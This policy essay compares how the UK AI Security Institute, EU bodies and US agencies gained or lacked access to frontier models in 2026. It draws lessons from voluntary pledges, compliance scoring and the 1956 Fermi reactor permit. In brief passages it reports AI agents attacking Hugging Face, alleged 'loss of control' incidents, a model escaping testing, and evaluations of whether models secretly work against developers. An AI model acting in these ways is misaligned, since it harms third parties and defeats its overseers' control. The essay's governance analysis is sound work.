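In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British institute, AISI, had no legal right to access the model but tested it and published an assessment the following week. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

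European authorities had less success getting access to the model. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about it, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, though it had not been able to run any tests. By 11 May the European Commission had met the company four or five times and still had no access, its spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged in a briefing (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

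A body with no powers got the model, and the Commission, a regulator with a statute, did not. But in April neither could compel Anthropic to hand over anything, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not take effect until 2 August. The case is therefore not evidence that legal power is useless or puts developers off, and we can't tell from it what compulsion would have added. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Regnier said in May the Commission would "ensure" it received access, if it needed it, once its powers took effect.

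The model was also not on general sale. Laura Caroli, who was involved in drafting the Act, told Politico that Anthropic could leave the EU out for this reason, as a release on the European market would have brought binding obligations. This gap in the law is limited, because the EU's guidelines count even internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

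Reputation may have set Britain's AISI apart from the EU's AI Office in April, even if law didn't. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a proven record. AISI had tested at least 16 models by then and had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could pay above standard rates, while the AI Office struggled to fill senior posts.

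I don't think reputation is the whole explanation, though. Schaefer also reported that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, and OpenAI offered the same "unknown quantity" its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. An inexperienced body could evidently get a model if the developer wanted it to have one.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times, which broke the story, called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but its launch announcement said that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

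The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, said that AISI still collaborated closely with the company and had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that Anthropic appeared to have complied. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if the US had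 finished reviewing Astra first. Ticong (2026) noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review.

The administration then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, and credited the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

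Accounts of the original instruction differ. Rozen described a request, while Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. The wording matters because a company may lawfully refuse a request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the instruction, which can be correct only if Anthropic had received it by 1 September. The reversal removed an obstacle but did not give AISI a right to access any model.

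The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to Mythos 5 and had begun testing it by 10 September, 39 days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before those powers took effect, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, and the Commission would not say whether pressure had made the difference. The American export restrictions of that summer may explain part of the delay between agreement and testing. Clubic presented the tests as an early application of Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out developers' duties. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office, not to ENISA.

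| Model | Announced or released in 2026 | British institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Tested it in April | No access by mid-May |
| Mythos 5 | June | Tested it | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access before release | ENISA had no access on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | ENISA got access about a week after launch |

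Neither yardstick would have predicted the difference in April, because Britain and the EU each had a dedicated AI body and neither body had any powers in effect. The founding count stayed the same throughout, but authority profiles did better in September because AISI's profile had always shown that a developer could leave at will. Even that entry was incomplete, because a foreign government could also interrupt the arrangement by talking to the developer.

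It is not obvious that a British statute would have helped. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". If McBride is right, Anthropic could have responded to a British testing law by keeping Mythos 5.1 out of Britain, with the White House's approval.

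The Commission may be in a stronger position. Ticong reported that Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is generally available but blocks some kinds of sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 does not. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission can argue that its power to evaluate models covers the one behind Mythos 5.1, regardless of who is allowed to buy the restricted version. The Commission is not known to have made this argument.

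### From the Seoul pledge to law

People who value the count of bodies founded can concede that pledges bind nobody and still argue that laws often develop from them. Their best example is the promise to publish a safety framework, which 16 companies made at Seoul in May 2024. Similar provisions appear in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and in California's SB 53, signed that September.

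The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign can rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show this some other way.

| | Seoul pledge | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company, in a framework it gives to the AI Office | The company, in a framework it publishes |
| If the risk is too high | The company promises not to develop or deploy the model | The company undertakes not to proceed until the risk is acceptable | The company must do what its own framework says |
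| Legal consequence of a breach | None | Possible fines for breaking the underlying duties in the AI Act | Civil penalties |

The Code and SB 53 both closely resemble the Seoul pledge, which could plausibly have influenced them. The AI Act required the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it organised the drafting of the Code. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. The pledge probably helped to spread that practice. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which the companies had accepted as their deadline.

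The timing weakens the case for giving Seoul the main credit, however. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, both before the summit. EU negotiators had also agreed on the AI Act's duties for the most capable models by December 2023. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required written safety protocols, in February 2024, three months before the companies met in Seoul. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but legislators in Sacramento already had the idea. The pledge and the laws may both derive from the policies that a few companies wrote for themselves in 2023.

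I suspect Seoul made the laws easier to pass by turning a practice of two or three companies into an industry norm, and that California would have legislated anyway. One law's influence on another is easier to establish. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and traces SB 53's approach to an expert report on frontier AI policy for California. Under that approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

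Bodies have a worse record than pledges. UNAEC ceased to exist after six years without gaining any powers. None of the nine institutes in the narrow founding count is known to have gained the power to give orders to a developer. The British Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but AISI still had no statutory powers in December 2026.

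The AI Office gained powers, but it is a poor example of a body gradually gaining authority. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and opened the office in 2024 to help enforce it, so work on the law began before the office existed.

According to Rozen, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This may or may not count as a binding power, because it becomes a legal duty only if a statute backs it.

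### Scoring companies on their promises

Pledges may not need to become law if companies keep them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether American companies had kept the promises they began making to President Biden in July 2023. They turned the eight commitments, which include outside testing, security and research on social risks, into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

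OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

These scores measure visible compliance. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, while one that presents its efforts well online may score higher than it deserves. Some of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, so a company that never built one could say it had committed to very little. Still, outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise if the evidence is secret. The study is better evidence that the pledges failed to produce accountability than that companies behaved badly.

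A high score would also have been hard to interpret. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that states may obey most of the treaties they sign because they choose ones that ask for little more than they were going to do anyway. They were responding to scholars who had inferred from the high rate of compliance that treaties need little enforcement. The paper defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements make cheating more profitable, so deterring it takes heavier punishment.

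Suppose writing a safety framework costs a company €200,000 in staff time, while abandoning a finished model costs it €1 billion. Fear of bad publicity may be enough to make the company write the framework. But if it has an even chance of getting away with releasing the model, the penalty would have to be at least €2 billion to make the release unprofitable. That is more than three times the €600 million the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, although losing the European market might cost the company more.

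By this reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI deserve little credit for keeping the part of the Seoul pledge about publishing a framework, because each already had one. The companies that wrote their first frameworks just before the deadline are better evidence that the pledge changed something. The six signatories on METR's list that published nothing are also useful evidence. They equal about a third of the original number of signatories, and if that many would rather break the pledge, keeping it must have taken some effort.

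A harder case came in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

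This goes much further than publishing a policy, and OpenAI linked it to its commitments under the White House Accord. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and California sued the company the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is impossible to say how much of the access resulted from the accord, because the company was under so much other pressure.

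The warning that compliance may not show a rule's effect also applies to binding law. Hardly anyone in the United States broke the AEC's monopoly on producing plutonium after 1946, but almost no private company had been planning to produce it.

### The Fermi reactor

A high score for binding authority is reassuring only if the body uses its powers to protect people. In 1956 the AEC had to decide whether to let a group of companies led by Detroit Edison build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fissionable material than it consumed. The AEC's own experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November.

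In June 1956 the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. On 4 August the AEC granted a construction permit anyway, over the dissent of one commissioner, Thomas Murray. The permit was conditional, and the companies still had to satisfy the AEC that the reactor was safe before they could operate it.

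The AEC's refusal would have been lawful and easy to enforce. But the AEC wanted the project it was judging to succeed, because it was trying to create a nuclear power industry. It had invited companies to propose demonstration plants and had offered this one help with research.

Trade unions challenged the permit and won in a federal appeals court in 1960. The Supreme Court reversed in June 1961 by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that the 1954 Act let the AEC put off its final judgment on safety until the companies applied to operate the reactor. The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating license after the companies had spent so much money. Brennan replied that the companies were building at their own risk, and that the Court could not assume the AEC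 would fail in its duty. Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought the momentum would by then favor the applicant, since no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used.

The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. A defender of the AEC can say that the safeguards it had required worked, and a critic can say that the advisers had been right to worry. I don't think the accident settles whether the permit was a mistake, but the decision to grant it shows that a regulator with full marks may choose not to stop something its own experts doubt.

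In response, Congress gave the AEC's advisory committee a basis in statute in 1957, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and made its reports public. Congress didn't give the AEC itself more power, since the agency already had plenty. The AEC could still overrule the committee, but the public could now see when it did.

Douglas's worry about momentum also applies fairly well to AI. The main AI laws give regulators no express power to stop training, so an official who doubts a model's safety will usually be looking at a finished product that the company has already spent a fortune on.

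### Staff, expertise and willingness to act

A body with good staff can get access that the law does not give it, and use it well. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had informed changes to its defences. This is the company's own account, but it matters because the testers changed something before release. AISI lost the chance to do that with Mythos 5.1. If it tests the model later, it may still find problems, but customers will already be using it.

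Legal power starts to matter when voluntary cooperation is not enough. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent binding requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In the same position, AISI could only have made another voluntary request.

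Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules to a model in testing, but that they would apply if the model escaped and affected the EU market. If a company challenges that reading in court, the Commission will need capable lawyers as well as testers.

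The American centre, CAISSI, shows that access may achieve little if the institution that has it is not in good order. Five leading developers have agreed to let it test their models, and the White House wanted American testing to come before Britain's. But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISSI may be finding serious problems and telling the right officials, but outsiders cannot know, much as they could not at first read the AEC advisers' views on the Fermi reactor.

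Willingness to act is the hardest of these qualities to record in a profile. The date a body first used a power helps somewhat, but the profile also needs to note what the body did with it. For example, the AEC used its licensing power in August 1956 to issue a permit.
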